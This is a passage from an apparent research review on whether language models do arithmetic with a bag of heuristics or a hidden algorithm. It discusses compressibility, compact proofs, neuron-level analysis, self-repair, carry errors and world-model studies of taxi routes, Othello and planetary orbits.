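At 16 bits per weight, these neurons take up 629 million bits. A table of all 500,500 additions with sums up to 999 needs only about 5 million, at 10 bits per answer. By this count, the heuristics take over a hundred times as many bits as memorizing the answers. But the same neurons also process ordinary text, and much of the precision in their weights may be unnecessary.

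Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, instead consider how far one can compress a network before its predictions get noticeably worse. A network that has memorized its training data needs a large share of its weights for the purpose and tolerates little compression. One with a general solution needs fewer and tolerates more. In their theory, the cost of describing what a network has learned depends on how many other settings of the weights would do nearly as well:

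length in bits = log₂(volume of all settings / volume of settings that behave almost identically).

If one setting in 1,024 would do, ten bits are enough, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

They estimated this kind of complexity for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with higher estimates were harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

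These figures describe whole models. To learn about arithmetic, one could reduce the precision of only the heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied, and record when the model starts to get sums wrong. The closest measurement so far is from GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula uses 27 numbers per neuron to describe an input that the neuron receives through 4,096 weights. The formula's description is about 150 times shorter than those weights, but it loses a quarter of what the neurons contribute, and it is unknown how long the corrections to restore that quarter would be.

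In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for short descriptions in the weights themselves. They split every weight matrix of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into pieces that each consist of two vectors. They train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input and still works without any combination of the others. To enforce this, an optimizer searches for the most damaging combination to remove. A piece can span several attention heads, so they do not have to assume that the components defined by the network's architecture are its natural units.

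Bushnaq and colleagues traced two circuits in detail, one that chooses gendered pronouns and one that closes brackets. The same method, applied to arithmetic, could show whether neurons for different ranges or last digits rely on the same pieces. But a short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. In the 64-digit adder, a method that looked for simple pieces might return all 2,080 checks without the schema that generates them.

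### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A proof that a network is accurate must account for everything that an explanation of the network leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this to test how good an explanation is. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running such a network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs proves how accurate it is, but this takes a lot of computation. Knowing how the network works should make a shorter proof possible.

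The networks turned out to pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and to copy whichever number gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues built 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees. These are the averages for three of them:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
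| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat numbers well below the largest as a group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation does not fit the networks exactly. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fit the explanation more closely. The method therefore measures both parts of the description length, the explanation and its errors. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations of neural networks, notes that compact proofs can assess an explanation regardless of how researchers found it. In principle, researchers could write one proof based on a bag of heuristics and another based on the Clock, and see which gives the better guarantee for its length.

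A proof has to allow for the worst case wherever something is unexplained. Many small errors may cancel out in practice, but unless one can show why, the proof has to treat them as if they all added up. One type of proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% for networks that were 99.9% accurate. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small.

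This would be a serious obstacle for a heuristic ensemble with thousands of uneven rules. Yip and colleagues avoided it in modular addition by treating the neurons as strips under a single curve, so that one argument covers them all. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLP layers, and nobody has produced a comparable proof for arithmetic in a large language model.

### What the three views predict

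| View of the ensemble | Shortest accurate description | Accuracy on closely related rules |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct kind of solution | Nearly as long as the list of rules | Uneven, and better for patterns that were common in training |
| An unrecognized algorithm | A short schema with few corrections | About equal |
| No sharp division | Between these, depending on how close a match one demands | Equal in some parts of the network and uneven in others |

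Finding a short schema that reproduces the network's rules, including their gaps, shows that the collection is compressible, but failing to find one proves very little. The first thousand digits of π seem to have no pattern, although a short program prints them, and no general method can determine the shortest description of an arbitrary object. Maar's schema for captures was only one of many possible. In modular addition, the loops and lines that Zhong and colleagues found remained unexplained for two years.

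Researchers also start the search expecting to succeed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists, among the working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, that circuits implement algorithms people can describe at some level. A researcher who assumes this can respond to every failed search by proposing another schema. To make the hidden-algorithm view testable, its defenders would have to say in advance how long a description, including its corrections, can get before they would accept that it is a list.

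## Whether reading neurons one at a time hides a shared computation

Researchers compiled the list of heuristics for arithmetic by examining one neuron at a time, and any search for a short rule behind the heuristics starts from such a list. If a network spreads a single computation over many neurons, each neuron will seem to follow a small rule of its own. The heuristics could then be an artifact of the method of analysis rather than a feature of the network.

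### Neurons that respond to the answer

The neuron in Llama 3-8B for answers between 150 and 180 depends on the difference between the two numbers. If other components compute that difference and the neuron reads their result, the difference is a shared intermediate result and the neuron is part of a larger procedure.

A neuron can detect a range without any such help. Attention heads copy both numbers to the equals sign. Suppose that each number's vector has a direction along which its size increases steadily, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. A neuron that gives the first number's size a positive weight and the second's a negative weight receives *u* = *a* − *b* as its input, and no other component has to work out the difference. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the incoming vector, one of which first passes through a function that is close to zero for most negative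 inputs. A single neuron could therefore have roughly the activation

ReLU(*u* − 150) × (180 − *u*).

For 226 − 68, the neuron's output is 8 × 22 = 176. The output is 0 if the difference is 100. If the difference is 200, it is 50 × (−20) = −1,000, so the neuron lowers the scores of the numbers it otherwise supports. Neurons in GPT-J and Pythia take only one reading, so a range in those models requires at least two neurons, one after the other. The steady direction needn't be very precise, since an error of a few units only blurs the edges of a range thirty numbers wide.

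The last digit is harder. The digit pairs 6 − 8 and 5 − 7 both give an answer ending in 8. Swapping their second digits gives 6 − 7 and 5 − 8, whose answers end in 9 and 7. By the argument Ameisen and colleagues made for sums, a neuron that adds one contribution from each number and applies a threshold can't respond to the first two pairs without also responding to at least one of the others. To tell them apart, it needs a nonlinear step first, such as a set of detectors for digit pairs.

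Multiplying two readings helps, but one product isn't enough for a clean result. If *x* and *y* are the angles of the two numbers on the period-10 dial, then

cos *x* cos *y* = ½ cos(*x* − *y*) + ½ cos(*x* + *y*),

and a neuron that computes this product responds as much to the last digit of the sum as to that of the difference. Adding the product sin *x* sin *y* removes the unwanted half. A neuron that responds cleanly to the last digit of an answer therefore points to earlier work by other neurons, whereas a range neuron may or may not depend on such work.

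A neuron's layer also hints at whether it relies on earlier computation. The main head that copies the first number to the equals sign is in layer 16 of Llama 3-8B, so an answer neuron in that layer has little earlier computation to use. The neuron for 150 to 180 is in layer 24. In the closely related Llama 3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found that neurons in layer 18 already do most of the adding. One could change the activity of those neurons to represent a different sum, then see whether range neurons in later layers respond to the new sum or to the original numbers.

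### Telling a wave from a range

A neuron that reads a shared representation can easily be mistaken for a separate rule. The argument below is derived from the published formulas and labelling procedure, and neither team reported it as a result.

Suppose a neuron's activation follows a wave in the answer with a period of 10 and a peak at 8. The neuron responds most strongly to 8, 18, 28 and so on, which is a remainder rule. (Nikankin and colleagues would call it a digit pattern, because they reserve the modulo label for divisors other than 10 and 100.) If the period is instead 100 and the peak is at 65, the neuron responds most strongly to a single stretch around 65 among answers below 100, so it looks like a range rule.

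Larger answers can help distinguish a neuron that follows a period-100 wave from one that responds to a single range. A wave neuron that peaks at 165 should also peak at 65 and 265, while a true range neuron should respond at neither. The sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark used barely test this, because answers from 0 to 198 cover fewer than two full cycles. They were also cautious about long waves. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, and the sine part of that wave overlapped with the helix's straight-line term.

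The subtractions in the heuristics study have answers up to 300, which covers three cycles of a period-100 wave. A pure wave of this kind would not meet the criterion for the label "150 to 180", because the neuron's 4,216 strongest subtractions would be spread over the peaks at 65, 165 and 265. Only a third of them would have answers near 165, far below the required 60%. The same wave would match the rule "6 in the tens place" on at least 90% of problems, so some of the tens-digit heuristics could be period-100 waves. One tens-digit neuron for addition gives the most support to 164, 163, 464, 363 and 63, and its top ten also include 963, although no sum in the study exceeded 600.

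A range label doesn't rule out a wave either, because other terms can hide the repetition. This table gives the responses of four imaginary neurons.

| Neuron follows | At 65 | At 165 | At 265 | At 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range 150–180 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A period-100 wave | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same wave plus a falling straight line | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Waves with periods of 100 and 200 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

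A straight-line term that weakens the peak at 265 strengthens the one at 65, so the test has to cover both sides. A period-200 wave is a bigger problem because it cancels both neighbouring peaks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark often found this period in the scores that GPT-J's neurons produce. Only answers beyond 300 would then reveal the wave being tested for. Llama's single-token numbers go up to 999, so the test can extend well past 300.

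One published range neuron may show the repetition. Nikankin and colleagues gave this neuron, in Llama's last layer, two labels, "sums from 240 to 270" and "5 in the tens place". Among all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, 9,060 have a sum with a 5 in the tens place, but only 2,555 of those have a sum between 250 and 259. The second label requires at least 5,436 of the 9,060 pairs that activate the neuron most strongly to have a sum with a 5 in the tens place. At least 2,881 of these must therefore have sums in other fifties, such as 150–159 or 350–359. If the strongest pairs included all those with sums in the 250s and the rest were random, the expected number would be about 480.

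If the labels follow the published procedure, this neuron's contribution recurs at intervals of about a hundred, even though the ten numbers it supports most all lie between 250 and 259. But the procedure multiplies a neuron's activity by its support for the correct answer, so someone would still have to check whether the activity alone recurs this way.

A second peak would show that the neuron follows a wave, but Fu and colleagues showed for number vectors that periodic patterns alone do not reveal how a network uses them. Interventions are needed to test whether the network uses that wave to add.

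### Whether the neuron is a fair unit

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers abandoned neurons for features too quickly. It compares circuits made of neurons with circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features.

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1-8B, where the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Earlier comparisons had used the combined output of each MLP layer instead of the activations of its neurons, which made the circuits about a hundred times larger. With the activations and a better estimate of each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated nearly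 all of it. These circuits were as small as those made of features. Working with neurons also avoids the errors that an imitation network introduces.

This makes the neuron a reasonable place to start, but the neurons in a small circuit are not necessarily separate rules. The 28 neurons that do most of the adding in Llama 3.1-8B, for example, jointly produce one result. When Arora and colleagues traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and had to sort these by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They list finding a principled way to group neurons as an unsolved problem.

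In an appendix, they looked for arithmetic neurons in the chat version of the same model, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For each property, such as "the sum ends in 7", they calculated how often a neuron contributes more to the output on a random sum with the property than on one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance. For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron scored above 0.9.

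They then tried remainders after division by every number from 2 to 9. Only 2 and 5 produced a strong neuron of their own, one each. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, every score stayed near chance. This is hard to explain if the neurons implement a miscellaneous collection of rules. A remainder after division by 3 would narrow down an answer as well as many other rules do, and one helped to single out 158 in the invented example. Yet Llama doesn't seem to use it for addition. The remainders it does use correspond to the short periods of the helix, 2, 5 and 10.

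The list of last-digit neurons contains another sign that the neurons follow the order of the digits, which Arora and colleagues do not discuss. Seven neurons appear under two different digits, and in all seven cases the digits are neighbours, such as 6 and 7 or 8 and 9. If the pairs were random, we would expect only one or two of the seven to be neighbours. Three of these neurons, all in layers 19 and 20, help with both digits, as a neuron following a broad period-10 wave would. In the other four, the sign of the activity or of its effect changes from one digit to the next, which a single wave of that period would not produce.

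The evidence is weaker for the tens digit. The tens-digit neurons were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suspect that they follow the approximate size of the sum instead. The tens-digit and range labels might therefore describe the same neurons, as one would also expect from a period-100 wave.

### When other components compensate

Ablating part of a network often changes how the rest behaves, which makes the ablation experiments in the heuristics study harder to interpret. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might have trained it to compensate.

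Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured on ordinary text how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is removed. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds directly to the logit of the correct next token. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This compensation was partial for many heads in later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

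Some of the repair happens without any component responding to the damage. Before it calculates the logits, the model divides the final vector by a scale factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If *S* is the scale factor before the ablation and *S*\* the one after, and no later component reacts, the logit changes by

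(*S*/*S*\* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*\*) × change in direct effect.

If a logit is 18, a direct effect falls by 0.5, and the scale ratio *S*/*S*\* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.36 − 0.51 = −0.15. The 2% difference in scale therefore offsets 70% of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that scaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

The method of ablation matters too. At the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model had its largest direct effect, setting the head's output to zero shortened the vector every time, while replacing it with activity from other text did so in 91% of cases. Nikankin and colleagues set their heuristic neurons to zero, so the accuracy they measured may partly reflect this rescaling. These figures can't be assumed to hold for their experiment, though, since they come from attention heads and ordinary text rather than neurons and arithmetic.

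Compensation could help decide between the views. If heuristics contribute to the answer independently, removing the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 should leave the activity of the last-digit neurons unchanged. If the neurons are steps in a procedure, removing an earlier one should change the activity of later ones. A researcher could remove one group of heuristic neurons, keep the scale factors fixed and record the activity of all the other neurons. The published experiments report accuracy after ablation, which can stay high either because the remaining heuristics are sufficient or because later neurons have adjusted.

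### Several explanations for one network

Even an experiment without such complications may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found 85 different circuits within this network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with the neurons' activity, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a single tiny network.

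Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not solve the problem. Several algorithms compute XOR, and they produce different intermediate results. One checks that at least one input is 1 and then that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found that both passed every intervention perfectly, in 159 different placements. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

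This is a strong reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as proof of one particular mechanism. But XOR has only four inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few cases to account for. Adding two numbers below 100 gives 10,000 cases. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, up to four. They acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who believes it doesn't should demonstrate that.

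Naganna and colleagues found that the most influential arithmetic neurons for symbols, code and word problems overlap most when one takes the top 50 to 100 per layer, and less with larger sets. This suggests looking at the neurons that work in several formats. An explanation of these core neurons has to hold in all three, which should rule out some rival explanations. The bag of heuristics and the Clock also make different predictions about individual neurons, such as the response at 265, but faithfulness scores don't test those predictions.

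### A control with known algorithms

The heuristic labels can be tested on a network known to use an algorithm. If most of its neurons also match a heuristic, then a high rate of matches in Llama is no evidence against an algorithm.

For modular addition, one can work out part of the answer on paper. Suppose that a neuron in a network that adds modulo 113 follows a wave in the answer with frequency 14 and a peak at 37. As before, the answers that activate it most are 37, 29, 45, 21 and 53, all of which leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. Fourteen of the 113 possible answers leave that remainder, and 11 or 12 of them are among the neuron's 14 strongest (two answers tie for the last place). Every answer has the same number of problems, so the match is at least 11/14, or about 79%, well above the 60% threshold. The neuron would get the label "remainder of 5 after division by 8", although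 the Clock never divides by 8.

The full procedure requires a complete network. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers to add numbers of 5, 6 or 10 digits and worked out the algorithm the models use. The models make at most one mistake in a million problems, and their weights are public.

These models write the answer from left to right, one digit per token, so they must settle every carry before writing the first digit. In 44444 + 55556 = 100000, a carry from the last column passes through all the others. The models sort each pair of digits into one of three classes:

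| Sum of the two digits | Carry | Number of digit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Definite | 45 |
| 9 | Only if one arrives from the right | 10 |
| 8 or less | None | 45 |

They then combine the classes from column to column. Here 4 + 6 produces a definite carry, and each 4 + 5 passes it on. An earlier one-layer model lacked this step and got about 1% of sums wrong, including 77778 + 22222.

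Someone who labelled the parts of such a model one by one could easily report a bag of heuristics. The part that detects a definite carry would look like a range rule, and the part that adds two digits and drops the ten would look like a last-digit rule. Quirke and colleagues describe a specific circuit for each kind of difficult case, with the circuits sharing intermediate results.

The models are an imperfect control because Quirke and colleagues established the roles of attention heads and whole MLP layers, not individual neurons. They only hypothesize that the MLP layers combine carries using small stored mappings. They also relied on ablation, one of the methods in question. Tracr, which compiles a written program into transformer weights, avoids this circularity because the algorithm is known from the start, but a compiled network may be tidier than any trained one. Either control would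 require adapting the labels, which Nikankin and colleagues designed for single-token numbers.

Nikankin and colleagues do not report a control of this kind. It is unclear whether anyone has run one since.

The wave formulas should also be tested against the opposite control, a network built from separate rules. Suppose a detector has an activation of 1 for answers ending in 8 and 0 for all others. By Fourier analysis, its activation is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula includes the waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2, which account for 56% of the variation in the detector's activation. A network made entirely of such detectors would therefore look substantially periodic, even if no part of it added two angles.

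## Whether errors and new tasks reveal heuristics

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't inspect its neurons, but they can see its mistakes. If each kind of mechanism fails in its own way, they might be able to tell from the mistakes alone which kind the model uses.

A lookup table fails on inputs it has no entry for, while a heuristic ensemble fails when its rules conflict or give the right answer too little support. The inputs an ensemble gets wrong should therefore share some pattern. An exact algorithm makes no errors in principle, but a network running one can still fail because its internal signals are noisy or the problem exceeds its capacity. These failures should become more common as inputs get longer or less familiar, regardless of which digits they contain. If the three mechanisms are not sharply divided, we should expect a mixture of these error patterns.

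### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes the answer to 147 + 255 one digit at a time has to write the 4 of 402 first. Whether that digit is 3 or 4 depends on carries, which column addition works out from right to left. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed that language models use a simple rule that predicts the carry into each column from only the next column to the right. If the digits there add up to 10 or more, there is a carry. If they add up to 8 or less, there is none. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on columns farther right, and the model guesses at random under this rule.

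The rule works for 147 + 293. The tens add up to 4 + 9 = 13, which gives a carry whatever the units are, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 440. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 4 + 5 = 9, and the units add up to 7 + 5 = 12, which sends a carry through the tens into the hundreds. The rule doesn't use the units, so half the time it gives 3 as the first digit instead of 4.

Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that write numbers digit by digit, on 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. These are the accuracies for the first digit:

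| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the rule would produce them. The last row is especially informative because 256 + 142 requires no carrying and would be among the easiest sums for a child. Missing entries in a lookup table would not cluster like this, and general noise would have affected the other rows too.

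But the models do better than the rule. A method that ignored the units would guess a carry equally often in the last two rows, so its accuracies there would add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must use some information about the units. That information may be weak. When Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activity just before the first digit, the probes recovered the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, where chance is about 10%.

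The rule's predicted average also needs correcting. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the rule should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the 97.5% for Mistral and 98.0% for Gemma when the prompt included a solved example. Their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but 9 is the most common, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs. On random numbers the rule would therefore score about 95%, so the close match is partly a coincidence.

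Adding more numbers is a harder test. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, and many more digit sums leave it uncertain. By the same calculation, accuracy on the first digit should fall to 87.8% with four numbers and 54% with eleven. Mistral and Gemma followed this decline closely when given a solved example, though they did somewhat worse than predicted with eight or more numbers.

Llama 3-8B writes three digits in one token, and it had no trouble with any of the five patterns. Six-digit answers take two tokens, and the same weakness appeared at the boundary between them. In 111,382 + 111,634, the tens produce a carry that passes through the hundreds, where 3 + 6 = 9, and into the thousands. Llama has to write the thousands digit before it starts on the second token, and its accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in sums like this.

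This is the clearest case of a named heuristic that predicts a language model's errors, but it does not show that the model uses a heuristic ensemble. Looking one column ahead is a short procedure that applies to every sum, so one could equally call it an unfinished algorithm. The early one-layer model that Quirke and colleagues trained failed on the same kind of sum because it lacked the step that combines carries. The errors show which information the model mostly fails to use, but not whether one component or hundreds of neurons carry out the rule.

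### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Errors are less informative when most possible answers are acceptable. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A high rate of legal moves in this game is therefore weak evidence of what a model knows.

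To study a more realistic case, they trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The models were never given the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, nearly every next turn that either model predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

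Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models treated equivalent situations alike. Two partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50.

They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model was not just making occasional random mistakes while following an accurate map.

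Finally, they forced the models off course by replacing some of their turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The table shows how many routes remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route model handles detours worse than the second row of the table suggests. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1% per turn, about two thirds of routes would have no detour. Nearly the same share of routes stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

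The shortest-route model seems to have learned how to continue a good route, but not how to navigate more generally. It isn't a plain lookup table, since none of the test pairs occurred in training. The random-walk model is harder to classify because it handled detours far better, yet its implied map was incoherent and it failed half of the tests with equivalent routes.

### The map inside the taxi model

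In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the same random-walk model (*World Modeling in Transformers*). Probes of the model's activity at layer 18 identified the intersection the taxi had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Another set of probes, one for each direction, predicted the intersection that a legal move would lead to. These were correct for 89% of moves from intersections left out of the probes' training.

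The model also uses this map. In one experiment, the taxi was one move from its destination, and Beckmann and colleagues edited the model's activity to represent a different intersection, also one move from the destination but on another side of it. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then output the move that would have been right from the new position. It never did so without the edit.

The errors come from the way the model stores positions. Vectors for thousands of intersections share a small part of its activity, so they overlap. On a long trip, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens. The vector for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model makes a move that would be legal at that intersection. Such trips were common in the tests, where starting points and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

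Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, so a taxi that confuses two of them still makes a legal move and can find its position again.

To confirm the diagnosis, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. The share of routes with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with deliberately unhelpful detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the score for equivalent routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The last two results are still well short of perfect, so weak position signals are only part of the explanation. In all 146 pairs of equivalent routes that the researchers examined, the model had placed both routes at the right intersection, but 94 pairs still failed the test because of later errors in the continuations.

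A model can therefore have a sound map and a general method for using it, and still make errors that seem to come from incoherent rules. These errors come from noise and limited capacity, but they are not random. A move that is illegal at one intersection is often legal at another that the model represents with a similar vector, so someone who saw only the routes could easily attribute the errors to conflicting heuristics.

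For the shortest-route model, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections and 23.5% of streets. Vafa and colleagues had read the current intersection correctly in 91% of test cases, but that average gives more weight to busy intersections, while the 12.7% figure counts all intersections equally. The original verdict therefore holds up much better for this model, and its failure under detours had suggested roughly the right conclusion.

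Conclusions about a network's map also depend on the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a 2025 study of the same task, used test routes that required planning no farther ahead than the training routes did, so that errors would better reflect the quality of the map. It also used a narrower network than the original random-walk model, with the same number of layers. Beckmann and colleagues found that such a network's map was about as good as the original model's, but the network lost its position only a third as often.

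*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence to study language models that write plans. It uses probes to test whether a model represents the current state and which actions are valid, and output probabilities to test whether the model accepts invalid actions.

### What a model extrapolates from

One can also test a model by giving it a new task. Somebody who understands Othello can learn a new fact about boards, such as who holds more of the edge, from a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea by further training a trained model on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the true state of the game or system. They then examine its answers for new inputs. If the model has learned to use that state, it should treat inputs with the same state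 alike and inputs with different states differently.

They tried this with planets. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and *r* is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. An automatic search for a formula that fit them gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

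Vafa and colleagues infer that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, and they cite both "bag of heuristics" studies in support. This inference goes too far, because all five formulas describe the predictions of one network after the same further training. If no short formula fits those predictions, the search will return a different, poorly fitting formula for each sample, whether the network contains many rules or a single complicated one.

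For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model on 100 labelled positions at a time. Over 100 such sets, they measured two things:

respecting the state = how often two move sequences leading to the same board get the same label;

distinguishing the state = how often two sequences leading to different boards get different labels.

Both are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on three ordinary questions about the board. The table compares two transformers. One had first learned to predict Othello moves, and its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. The other started from random weights.

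| Test | Random weights | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the state | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishing the state | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

On the random labels, learning Othello gave the transformer no advantage, and it became worse at telling boards apart. It was most likely to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves, where the second score was 0.458, compared with 0.625 for boards whose legal moves differed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates from the set of legal moves instead of from the board.

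The other three rows suggest the opposite, since all three questions depend on the board and training on Othello helped with each. The random-label task is unusual because nothing about a board predicts its label. A model that represented the board perfectly would reasonably give similar boards the same label, and the test counts that as a failure to distinguish them. The test positions were also fairly similar, since they all came from 210 orderings of ten opening moves.

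An earlier behavioural test had given the opposite result. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also examined the Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained on random games. It recognized equivalent positions well, and forced moves hardly affected its play. A version trained on championship games failed both tests. Random games cover far more positions, which would help a set of pattern detectors as much as a general procedure. The random-game network is also the kind in which the 2024 team found separate neurons for most patterns of legal moves.

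### Replies to the orbit experiment

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the additional training damages what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but used a linear probe to predict the force from the model's activations, leaving its weights unchanged. Across 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full retraining on the force task, the model's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05. A probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy depended on what the trained network had computed.

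They also found that, after the retraining, neurons that had tracked a planet's speed and its distance from the star did so less closely, while information about mass survived. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow training examples, in which every star had the same mass. This can't be the full explanation, because Vafa and colleagues obtained their strange formulas after training on thousands of systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

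Retraining can also make a model seem to have known more than it did. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks had not learned to predict the explosion well, and probes found almost nothing in them about its energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full retraining raised the correlation to 0.71, but the network had learned the new task from the new examples, so its success revealed little about what it had known before.

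Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original model did not learn Newton's law and attribute this to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, the best linear prediction of position from the token vectors had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds, which makes distances hard to calculate. Later layers may partly correct this, since Internò and colleagues could decode the force best from one of the deeper layers.

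Liu and colleagues then trained their own models on exact coordinates with a little noise added, and varied how many past positions the models could use. They probed the models for the force, which Newton's method requires, and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, which Kepler's requires.

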